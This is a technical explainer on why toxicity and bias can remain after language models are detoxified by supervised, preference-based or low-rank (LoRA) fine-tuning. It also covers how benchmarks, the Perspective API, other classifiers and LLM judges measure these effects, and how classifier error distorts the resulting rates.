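# Toxicity and bias that remain after language models are detoxified by cheap fine-tuning

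## Toxic text, bias and cheap fine-tuning

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage in the style of its sources. Some of those sources are abusive and many more contain stereotypes, so a base model can produce insults and prejudice. Detoxification is any change that developers make to reduce toxic output. They often use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples that show the wanted behaviour.

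Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during pretraining. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is cheaper and changes only a small set of added or selected weights. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (Das, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) reported cases in which the cheaper method left more toxicity behind than full fine-tuning, and researchers have since disagreed over whether it detoxifies a model as thoroughly.

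### Where the toxic text comes from

The toxicity in language models' output comes mostly from their training data. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a commercial toxicity classifier, Perspective API, over the web text on which OpenAI had pretrained GPT-2. The classifier rated about 4.3% of the documents as toxic. Although OpenAI had already applied a blocklist of offensive Reddit forums, the corpus still held at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on one quarantined forum and 4,000 from a banned one called WhiteRights.

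Later corpora also contain toxic text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label three million web pages. They estimated that 4.1% of Common Crawl, a raw crawl of the web, was toxic, as were 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb, two filtered corpora. Their definition of toxic text is broader than Perspective's and includes health disinformation and instructions for fraud, so it is a coincidence that 4.1% is close to the GPT-2 figure.

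A few per cent of toxic text in the training data has a large effect because a base model is trained to continue a text plausibly. If the opening reads like the start of a hostile thread, a hostile continuation is plausible. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from web text and sampled 25 continuations of each. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic openings and 48% of the harmless ones. These figures are close to a worst case because they count any toxic result in 25 tries, and the rate for a single try would be much lower. Another of their results is harder to explain by the training data alone. CTRL, a model that takes a tag for the kind of text to imitate, produced much less toxicity than the other models when it used its Wikipedia tag and had no opening to continue. With the same tag, it still produced at least one toxic continuation for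 44% of the harmless openings.

Newer base models do the same. Mendu and colleagues tested six from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. On average, the models produced toxic continuations for 76% of toxic openings and 12% of the others. OPT's developers suspected that training on unmoderated social media text had made the open model more prone to toxic output than two rivals, but they did not test this by training without that text (*OPT*, 2022).

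Models pick up stereotypes the same way, even when no single document is abusive. If a corpus mentions women alongside nursing more often than alongside surgery, a good next-word predictor will too. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) treats this as unavoidable for any large, unconstrained sample of internet writing. Gaps in the data also matter, because a model trained on little writing by or about a group will generalise from what it has. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) points out that training can amplify a skew beyond its level in the data.

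### Toxicity and bias are different things

Toxicity here means abusive, hateful or demeaning text, which in practice is whatever a stated classifier, judge or annotator marks as such. Perspective's developers define it as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive people out of a discussion, but people differ about what is rude. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets "offensive" if they were in African American English. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate that dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A toxicity rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the classifier, judge or annotators that produced it.

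Bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes, associates or treats social groups, whether or not the wording is toxic. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark project, defines it more briefly as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice".

Toxicity and bias can each occur without the other. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of both cases. A model completes "The man was known as" with "an experienced doctor", and the same sentence about a woman with "a beautiful nurse". Neither completion is insulting, and the bias is plain only when the two are compared. In another example, one character crudely tells a friend that the friend has no money and no friends, which is toxic but doesn't concern any group.

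So toxicity is a property of a text, which a classifier can score one sentence at a time, while bias is a property of a distribution. Yang and colleagues write it as the total variation distance between what the model produces for group 0 and for group 1:

$$D_{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|\,p(x\mid a=0) - p(x\mid a=1)\,\big|$$

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model continues a sentence about a man with "doctor" 30% of the time and "nurse" 5%, and a sentence about a woman with "doctor" 10% and "nurse" 25%, while every other continuation has the same probability in both cases. The distance between the two distributions is half of 0.20 + 0.20, or 0.20, a difference that no single sentence in the sample could reveal.

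Gallegos and colleagues list toxicity as one form of social bias, alongside stereotyping, erasure and derogatory language, arguing that all of them grow out of the same inequalities of power. This makes some sense as social theory, but it is risky for measurement because a fall in toxicity would automatically count as a fall in bias, which the evidence contradicts. When Yang and colleagues compared several treated versions of GPT-2, the detoxification method that cut toxicity most, DExperts, left the model with more measured bias than it had at the start. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly reports that, in models trained on deliberately corrupted data, some outputs with low toxicity scores still used polite language to portray speakers of African American English as lazy or as thugs.

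### What developers train on

The simplest method is to remove toxic documents from a collection of ordinary text and continue pretraining on the rest. Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with documents from an open replica of its corpus. The share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%, and the share of toxic prompts that did so fell from 88% to 59%. This was among the best methods they tried, but it did not eliminate toxic output. Clean documents presumably contain few toxic passages like those prompts, so the model gets little practice at continuing them without toxicity. Gehman and colleagues also warn that filtering with Perspective could remove writing by African American authors.

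A counterfactual completion is a harmless continuation that a person or model writes to replace a toxic one for the same prompt, so training on it targets the bad behaviour directly. Das and colleagues gave the original model prompts about gender, sexual orientation and religion. A second model, Tulu, identified the toxic or stereotyped completions, wrote five rounds of harmless replacements, and later evaluated the results. Using one model for all three tasks saves work, but if Tulu fails to detect a stereotype, the training data will contain no replacement for it and the test will not count it.

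A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. In the usual recipe, set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the model produces both answers and a person chooses between them. A toxic completion and its counterfactual also make a natural pair. But the labels in detoxification data can introduce a bias that the developer didn't intend and the model didn't have before. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) signed answers with first names that suggest a gender and a race, and simulated annotators who shared a mild preference for some of the names. The model initially treated the names evenly, but after ordinary preference training it gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96.

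### Two training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given example answers. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\Phi$ for the weights, it seeks

$$\max_{\Phi}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

The objective is to make each token of the example answer as probable as possible, given the prompt and the tokens before it. With counterfactual completions, $y$ is the harmless replacement, and with clean text, $y$ is the document and there is no separate prompt. The toxic completion does not appear in the formula. Its probability falls only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one, and the formula does not target the decrease at that completion in particular.

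Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does name the toxic answer. It trains on triples of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, so $g(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. At the first step the two models are identical, so $g$ is zero for both answers and the loss on every pair is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, about 0.69. The loss falls as $g$ for the preferred answer increases relative to $g$ for the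 rejected one.

Two features of this formula affect how much toxicity remains. First, Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient gives a pair a large weight while the model ranks it wrongly and a smaller weight once the model ranks it correctly. Second, the ideal solution reweights the original model. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward that the preferences imply, and then rescaled. As long as rewards are finite, every answer that the original model could give keeps a nonzero probability. How much this matters depends on $\beta$. If a toxic answer's reward is one unit lower than its rival's, its odds against that rival fall by a factor of about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The larger reduction effectively eliminates the answer for most purposes, at least on prompts like those in the training data.

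### LoRA and its relatives

Developers can use either objective with full fine-tuning or with a method that needs fewer resources. Full fine-tuning is demanding largely because of the memory it uses. For every weight being trained, the computer must store the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages, often at higher precision than it needs for running the model. As models grew, many developers no longer had enough memory for full fine-tuning.

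The most popular way round it is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns an addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$. Both are thin, because the developer picks a rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the addition; Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from an AI company, uses 32, so that at rank 8 the factor in front is 4. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is then zero, and the model at step zero is exactly the original. (Zeros in both would not work: the gradient of each matrix depends on the other, so neither would ever move.)

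A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size, has 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), using these same dimensions, gives the number of weights in the two LoRA matrices together as $r(d+k)$. At rank 8 this is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 trainable weights, or 0.39% of the original. At rank 2 it is 16,384, just under 0.1%. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they used rank 4 on two matrices per layer, the file that stores the result of training shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

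A rank-8 adapter limits how fine-tuning can change a matrix. $A$ maps 4,096 input numbers to eight, and $B$ maps those eight to 4,096 outputs. $A$ therefore assigns zero to at least 4,088 independent directions of input, and an input made up only of those directions produces the same output from the layer as it did before fine-tuning. But real inputs mix many directions, and a model has dozens or hundreds of matrices, each with its own adapter, so toxic behaviour need not lie in the directions that one adapter leaves unchanged. Even a rank-1 change can be large, because its size depends on training settings such as the learning rate and is not limited by its rank.

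It is still unclear how many directions detoxification needs. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that fine-tuning needs few, and a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3 on their tasks, which included turning questions into database queries and summarising conversations. They did not test detoxification, and unlearning toxic language that is spread across much of the web may be a different kind of task from learning a format.

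Because LoRA never changes $W$, anyone who holds the adapter can subtract $BA$ and recover the original model, including its toxicity. Hu and colleagues present this as a convenience, since an operator can quickly swap one task's adapter for another's. Thinking Machines also sees an advantage in keeping many adapters on one server with a single set of unchanged weights.

Bottleneck adapters and prefix tuning are related methods that predate LoRA. Bottleneck adapters are small extra layers, narrow in the middle, that the developer inserts into each block of the frozen network. The developer trains only these layers, which add some delay when the model runs. Prefix tuning also keeps the network frozen and trains a set of artificial vectors placed before the user's text. These vectors take up part of the length the model can read.

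### What counts as residue

Residue is toxic or biased behaviour of the original model that remains after detoxification, either openly, in the model's ordinary output, or latently, meaning that some stated procedure can bring it out. The original model is the one that was detoxified, usually a base model but sometimes one that had already had some tuning. To show that behaviour is residue, a researcher must therefore run the same test on the model before and after detoxification. The preference for certain names in the experiment by Ferrara and colleagues was not residue, because the training had created it.

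Behaviour can survive fine-tuning in four ways, which need different tests. The simplest is retained behaviour, where the same prompts still produce the same abuse, perhaps less often. For example, after fine-tuning on clean text, GPT-2 could still produce toxic text from 23% of harmless prompts.

Hidden behaviour no longer shows, but someone can recover it without new training by changing the prompt or removing the adapter. In the same experiment by Gehman and colleagues, the treated GPT-2 writing without a prompt produced at least one toxic sample in 9% of sets of 25, down from 33%, but toxic openings still led it to produce toxic text 59% of the time. A developer who tested it only without prompts might have been satisfied. Gehman and colleagues questioned whether a model can ever fully forget toxic material, and suggested that toxic examples may be more salient in training and so harder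 to unlearn.

Unwanted behaviour may also move to another group, task or language instead of disappearing. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), from the vendor Enkrypt AI, describes a model that declines to choose between a Brahmin and a member of the Dalit caste Chamar for the head of a temple committee, yet picks "Brahmin" to fill the blank in a sentence about a person whom others thought pure and sacred. The paper's figures support its title less clearly than this example does. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the direct questions and only 1.6% of the sentence completions, but when it did answer, its choices were more stereotyped on the direct questions (100%) than on the completions (57%). It looks as though refusals hid part of a bias that had never gone away. The study also had no untreated version of the model for comparison, so it cannot show that any bias moved.

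*Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed, 2026) has the same difficulty. It analyses 450,000 completions about women, men and people in general from 15 OpenAI models. Clusters of text about sexual violence, mostly in the completions about women, vanish by GPT-4. In GPT-5, 701 out of 10,000 completions about men name breast cancer, while none about women do. Wyer and colleagues call this a transformation of harm, though they note that outputs alone cannot show whether anything was deleted inside a model. But GPT-2 and GPT-5 differ in far more than their safety training, and the breast cancer gap could as easily be a new asymmetry as an old one in a different form. To show that an old association had changed form, a researcher would have to find it in the original model and trace it from there.

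In the remaining case, returning behaviour, the behaviour reappears only after further training. For example, a hospital might buy a detoxified model, fine-tune it on its own harmless records, and find that it has become abusive again. Because the records were harmless, this suggests that some of the original toxicity remained after detoxification. If the records had been abusive, the toxicity might have been new.

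All four can follow any detoxification, including full fine-tuning. Blaming a cheap method therefore requires showing that it leaves more toxicity or bias than full fine-tuning does under the same conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model completes 40% of a set of prompts toxically, the LoRA-tuned version 18%, and the fully tuned version 10%. Of LoRA's 18 points, 10 would probably have remained after full fine-tuning too, so only the other 8 can be attributed to LoRA. A study that reported only the 40% and the 18% would show that detoxification was incomplete, but not whether low rank contributed. If the fully tuned model had come out at 20%, LoRA would have left less toxicity than full fine-tuning.

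Even the 8-point gap is reliable only if both versions had the same data, prompts and judge, each had training settings that suited it, and the test used enough prompts. With 100 prompts and one completion for each, the 95% confidence interval for this invented gap runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the two methods might not differ at all. With 1,000 prompts, it narrows to between 5 and 11 points.

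## Measuring toxic output

A reported toxicity rate depends on the prompts, the sampling settings, the scorer, the threshold and how the researcher combines the scores. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) state all of these in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. They gave each model 2,400 prompts and took its most probable continuation of each, up to 50 tokens long. A hate-speech classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and they counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. The base model Llama-3.1-8B produced toxic continuations for 7.8% of prompts, compared with 4.1% for its developer's instruction-tuned version.

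Those figures depend largely on the mix of prompts. Of the 2,400 prompts, 1,000 were chosen at random from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, and another 1,000 came from the part of it that Perspective API had rated severely toxic. The other 400 concerned race, gender, age and religion. The base model produced toxic text for 14.0% of the severe prompts but only 2.1% of the random ones. If Hawkins and colleagues had used only the random prompts, they would have reported a fall from 21 toxic outputs to 10, which is small enough that chance could account for part of it.

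### Three prompt sets

For RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues cut sentences from English web text in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, so toxic sentences are far more common in the set than on the web. For 327 prompts, every model they tested, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were harmless and ended inside an open quotation mark or with a phrase such as "full of".

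The set's prompts are half-sentences from web pages, which are not much like questions to a chatbot, so the set is a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation. It also labels prompts by their Perspective scores, so a veiled insult that Perspective scores low counts as a non-toxic prompt.

HONEST uses short templates about people, such as "The woman dreams of being a ___". Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, combined 28 identity terms, half male and half female, with 15 templates to make 420 prompts in each of six languages. They then looked for the model's completions in HurtLex, a multilingual list of hurtful words. With $T$ for the set of filled templates and $K$ for the number of top completions they checked for each, the score is

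$$\text{HONEST} = \frac{1}{|T|\,K}\sum_{t\in T}\ \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top-}K(t)} \mathbb{1}[\,c \text{ contains a HurtLex word}\,]$$

Scoring text against a fixed word list is reproducible, which the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) counts as a strength. But word lists ignore meaning, so they flag "He is gay" as hurtful and miss insults made of ordinary words. Nozza and colleagues found that the Italian list had only the masculine forms of words like "clown" and "moron", so it missed some insults to women. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) reports that the Arabic and German lists lacked hurtful words specific to those languages, which lowered the scores of models that used such words. The original templates also leave out non-binary people.

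Completion length also affects the HONEST score. At $K=20$, the English GPT-2 scored 13.0% and BERT-base, an older model that fills in a single blank, scored 3.6%. Nozza and colleagues attribute the general gap between the two kinds of model to GPT-2 writing several words where BERT supplies one, which gives it more chances to match the list. A detoxified model could therefore improve its score simply by writing shorter answers.

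*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) focuses on veiled hostility. Its dataset contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, all written by GPT-3, and 98.2% of them contain no profanity or slurs. Each prompt lists example sentences about one group, and GPT-3 adds another in a similar style. A harmless list might begin with "many impactful people are of asian descent". A toxic list contains human-written insults from hate forums and Reddit, chosen because they avoid obvious abuse.

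Such a list strongly encourages imitation, so a high toxicity rate on ToxiGen shows how a model responds when someone steers it toward toxic text. The set contains little open abuse, and its choice of groups reflects American society. Its labels are also noisy, because each statement takes the label of the prompt that produced it. When Hartvigsen and colleagues had people check a sample of ordinary GPT-3 output, the raters agreed with 95.2% of the non-toxic labels but only 67.7% of the toxic ones.

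### From scores to a rate

Suppose that a researcher has $N$ prompts, samples $K$ continuations of each, and obtains a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for continuation $j$ of prompt $i$. The toxicity rate at threshold $\tau$ is the share of all continuations that reach the threshold:

$$R_\tau = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[\,s_{ij}\ge\tau\,]$$

Gehman and colleagues instead reported the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, together with the expected maximum toxicity, which is the average over prompts of the worst score each one produced:

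$$P_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\max_j s_{ij}\ge\tau\big], \qquad \text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j s_{ij}$$

For GPT-2, the expected maximum over 25 samples was 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.51 after the others.

Both of these measures rise with the number of samples. If every continuation had an independent 3% chance of being toxic, 26% of prompts would yield at least one toxic continuation in 10 tries, and 53% would in 25. If detoxification halved that chance to 1.5%, the 25-try figure would fall only to 31%, a reduction of about two fifths. The expected maximum behaves similarly. For GPT-2 writing without a prompt, this maximum was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100.

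The toxicity measure in Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, part of the company's widely used Evaluate library, also has a "maximum" setting, but it returns a different quantity, the single highest score in the whole test. One bad output is enough to keep that score high. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) report a similar figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*. Their detoxification cut the share of toxic outputs from 39.5% to 20.0%, but the highest score fell only from 96.8% to 90.6%.

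Sampling settings vary as much as the metrics. Gehman and colleagues generated up to 20 tokens per continuation, sampling at each step from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, used 10 continuations of up to 512 tokens at temperature 0.7 (lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly). Hawkins and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most probable token.

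Testing at temperature 0 makes results repeatable but can hide remaining toxicity. If a model would produce an insult 30% of the time and something polite otherwise, the insult may never appear in the test. Preference training leaves toxic answers some probability, and users normally get sampled text, so a detoxified model could appear non-toxic at temperature 0 and still be abusive to some users.

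### Perspective and the RoBERTa classifier

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, offers Perspective API for free. Gehman and colleagues checked its scores against their own judgments and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, but only 80% on 100 pieces of GPT-2 output. With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the API is as accurate on machine text as on human writing.

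Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability, because Jigsaw calibrates it. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw calibrated it on a set in which half the texts were toxic. In such a set, a text that scores 0.5 has an even chance of being toxic. If only 5% of a model's outputs are toxic and the classifier otherwise behaves the same, a text with that score has about a 5% chance. So as detoxification makes toxic outputs rarer, the texts flagged at a fixed threshold of 0.5 become less likely to be toxic. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) stresses that the score also does not measure severity. An expected maximum of 0.75 means that the worst outputs are probably toxic by Perspective's standard, but they could be anything from rude to vile.

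Hartmann and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, report that Perspective misses implicit hate speech and flags reclaimed slurs. They also report that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. A 512-token continuation is usually about four times as long, so it would miss abuse near the end.

Hawkins and colleagues used the default classifier in Hugging Face's library, a version of the small language model RoBERTa fine-tuned to detect hate speech. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Learning from the Worst*. Over four rounds, they had 20 trained annotators write texts to fool a classifier, then retrained it on the results. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for hate-speech detectors, rose from 60% to 95%. The annotators also made small edits that turned hateful texts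 into harmless ones, for instance by quoting the hateful remark to comment on it. This should help the classifier distinguish an attack from a discussion of one.

Vidgen and colleagues define hate as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or gender, and they excluded some targets, including men and white people. The library's "toxicity" score is therefore a measure of hate speech, and a crude personal insult should score low. But a sentence in Hugging Face's own documentation that insults an unnamed man without mentioning any group scores 0.86. Rates from this classifier and from Perspective are based on different definitions, and neither classifier follows its definition exactly.

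### Perspective's closure

Perspective will be available only until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. Most of the others tested it as a toxicity detector or used it to study online discussion.

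One of the main criticisms is that Jigsaw silently retrained its scoring model, without version numbers, so the same text could get different scores at different times. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, 2023) reports that the expected maximum toxicity of GPT-3's continuations of toxic prompts dropped from 0.75 to 0.62 when the same texts were rescored. Rescoring also moved one OpenAI model by 11 places out of 37 in the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models ranking.

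A drop of 0.13 is large enough to be mistaken for successful detoxification. A researcher who scored a treated model in 2023 and compared the result with the untreated model's score from a 2020 paper would have found an improvement even if the treatment did nothing. Both sets of outputs need to be scored with the same version of the classifier, and nobody will be able to rescore old outputs with Perspective once it closes.

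The other criticism is that the same tool filters training data, supplies labels and grades models. Developers removed documents that Perspective flagged from their training data. Researchers used its scores as labels to train new classifiers and detoxification methods, then graded the resulting models with Perspective again. An insult that Perspective misses therefore goes unnoticed at every stage, as with the Tulu model in the study by Das and colleagues. The filtering experiment by Gehman and colleagues has the same problem, because they used Perspective's scores both to select the clean documents and to measure the improvement.

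In a position paper, Hartmann and colleagues concede that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Its closed competitors may be no better. To preserve some of the record, they released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. Researchers can use these scores as a fixed reference for those texts, but the scores won't cover anything a model writes in 2027.

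### What can replace it

Detoxify, an open, downloadable classifier, is the most popular alternative to Perspective. Because its training data come from Jigsaw's public competitions, its definition of toxicity is close to Perspective's. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable models that take a written policy as part of their input. This makes the definition of toxicity explicit, but studies that use different policies will measure different things.

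Many researchers now use a general language model as a judge. The best direct comparison with the older classifiers is *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026). They had 15 people rate each of 521 machine-written sentences for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7, and tested ten language models with various prompts and rating scales. On average, the judges' overall bias was 0.16 points, while Perspective rated the sentences 0.82 points too low and Detoxify 1.03 points too low. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff had to convert their probabilities into severity ratings. The judges were also less accurate on individual sentences, where most of their designs were off by more than half a point on average.

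The choice of model affected the judges' ratings most, but the rating scale mattered too. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral". A study that changed its judge or scale between tests could therefore report a change in toxicity even if the outputs were just as toxic as before.

The advantage of judges is less clear on yes-or-no decisions. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini on about 7,800 machine-written texts that people had already labelled. It detected 91.8% of the hateful texts, and 81.7% of the texts it flagged were hateful. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.865, compared with 0.864 for TweetHate, the best specialised classifier in the original study. GPT-5-mini's score was 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts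 about Black people, but 0.96 for texts about Christians.

Becker and colleagues also checked 100 outputs from each of nine models by hand. The judge's labels differed from theirs on 36% of the outputs from OPT, a base model, and on none of those from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, two recent models that mostly refused to answer. Refusals are easier to label than a base model's rambling text, so in a before-and-after test of detoxification, the judge is likely to be less reliable on the original model.

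In languages other than English, language-model judges seem to be a better choice than toxicity classifiers. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared a toxicity classifier with several language models on nine languages. Chinese was the only language in which the classifier matched human ratings better than all of the models did.

A language model used to label toxicity can agree well with people overall and still make a systematic error. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), a study of online discussions, found that language models tend to mistake addressing someone as "you" for toxicity. Replies deeper in a thread address people more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply when Anthropic's Haiku model labeled it, but fell slightly when people did. Instruction-tuned models address the user far more than base models do, so the same error might inflate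 the measured toxicity of a model after detoxification, though Yue did not test this.

### How classifier error distorts a residue

Sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless texts that it leaves alone. If the true toxicity rate is $\pi$, the classifier will on average report

$$\text{reported rate} = \pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

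In an invented example, 20% of the original model's outputs are toxic, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.98. The measured rate is 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 13.6%. Detoxification then halves the true rate to 10%, but it mostly removes open abuse, and the classifier detects only 30% of the subtler toxic text that remains. The measured rate is now 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 4.8%, a fall of about two thirds, although the true rate fell by only half.

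Researchers can solve the equation for $\pi$ to correct a reported rate, but they need the right sensitivity. In this example, correcting the second reading with the old value of 0.6 gives an estimate of 4.8%, when the true rate is 10%. To measure the sensitivity, people have to label a sample of the detoxified model's own outputs.

This also affects comparisons between fine-tuning methods. Suppose that LoRA and full fine-tuning both leave a true toxicity rate of 10%, but what remains after LoRA is open abuse, which the classifier detects 60% of the time, and what remains after full fine-tuning is the subtler kind. The measured rates would be 7.8% for LoRA and 4.8% for full fine-tuning. A researcher would report that LoRA left more toxicity, although both left the same amount.

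False alarms instead inflate the measured toxicity rate, and they matter more as toxicity becomes rarer. Becker and colleagues' counts imply that GPT-5-mini flagged about 18% of the harmless texts as toxic. With error rates like those, a true fall in toxicity from 20% to 5% would be measured as a fall from 33% to 22%, and most of the texts still flagged would be harmless. False alarms were probably more common here than in an ordinary test because all the texts were about identity groups, but a judge of this kind could still make successful detoxification look like a failure.

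The obvious remedy is to have people label texts, and using a judge as well reduces the number of labels needed. Yue's method uses the judge's scores to choose which texts people should label, then uses their labels to correct the judge's estimates for the rest. In simulations of the online discussions, its error margins were reliable with 250 or more human labels.

### Training prompts and repeated text

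A low rate of toxic output on the prompts that a developer used in training shows only that the model learned those cases. The model may have learned to avoid toxic language in general, or only to reply politely to familiar openings. Both would produce the same low rate, so the only way to distinguish them is to test the model on new prompts.

New prompts from the same source as the training prompts are also a weak test. Zhang and colleagues had each model rewrite its own toxic outputs and then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions. They used 20,000 samples from ToxiGen for training and 4,000 others for testing. But Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen's prompts from random subsets of a small pool of example sentences for each group, so the training and test prompts can share many sentences. After Zhang and colleagues' training, 20.0% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's outputs were toxic,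 compared with 25.3% and 27.8% after training on two rival datasets. Some of that difference may come from familiarity with ToxiGen's prompts, since the rival datasets did not come from ToxiGen.

Vidgen and colleagues found the same problem with a classifier. It performed well when the same annotators had written the training and test texts, but much worse when the test texts came from annotators who had not contributed to the training data. A stronger test of detoxification would hold out whole groups or use a different collection of prompts.

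Text that repeats the prompt is difficult to score even with new prompts. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model, found that the toxicity of continuations closely followed that of the prompt, partly because models repeat phrases from the prompt. In the human-written sentences of RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity of the second half is almost unrelated to that of the first.

Suppose the prompt is a slur-filled claim about immigrants. One model repeats the claim to reject it, and another replies, "Yes, everyone knows that." A classifier that sees only the continuation may flag the first reply and pass the second. If it also sees the prompt, it may flag both, because the slurs are in the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective often labels replies to hate speech as hateful for this reason. A judge that reads the prompt and continuation separately is more likely to tell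 agreement from rejection, but only if its instructions specify which one to score.

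## Measuring bias and looking inside the model

Bias is easiest to measure when a model makes decisions that have right answers, because a researcher can then compare its mistakes across groups. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to flag hateful posts. They test it on 100 posts about group A, half of them hateful, and 100 posts about group B, 20 of them hateful. These are invented results for two versions of the classifier:

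| Classifier | Posts about | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | All posts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Group A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 80% |
| First | Group B | 16 of 20 | 34 of 80 | 50% | 62% |
| Second | Group A | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% | 90% |
| Second | Group B | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 26% | 90% |

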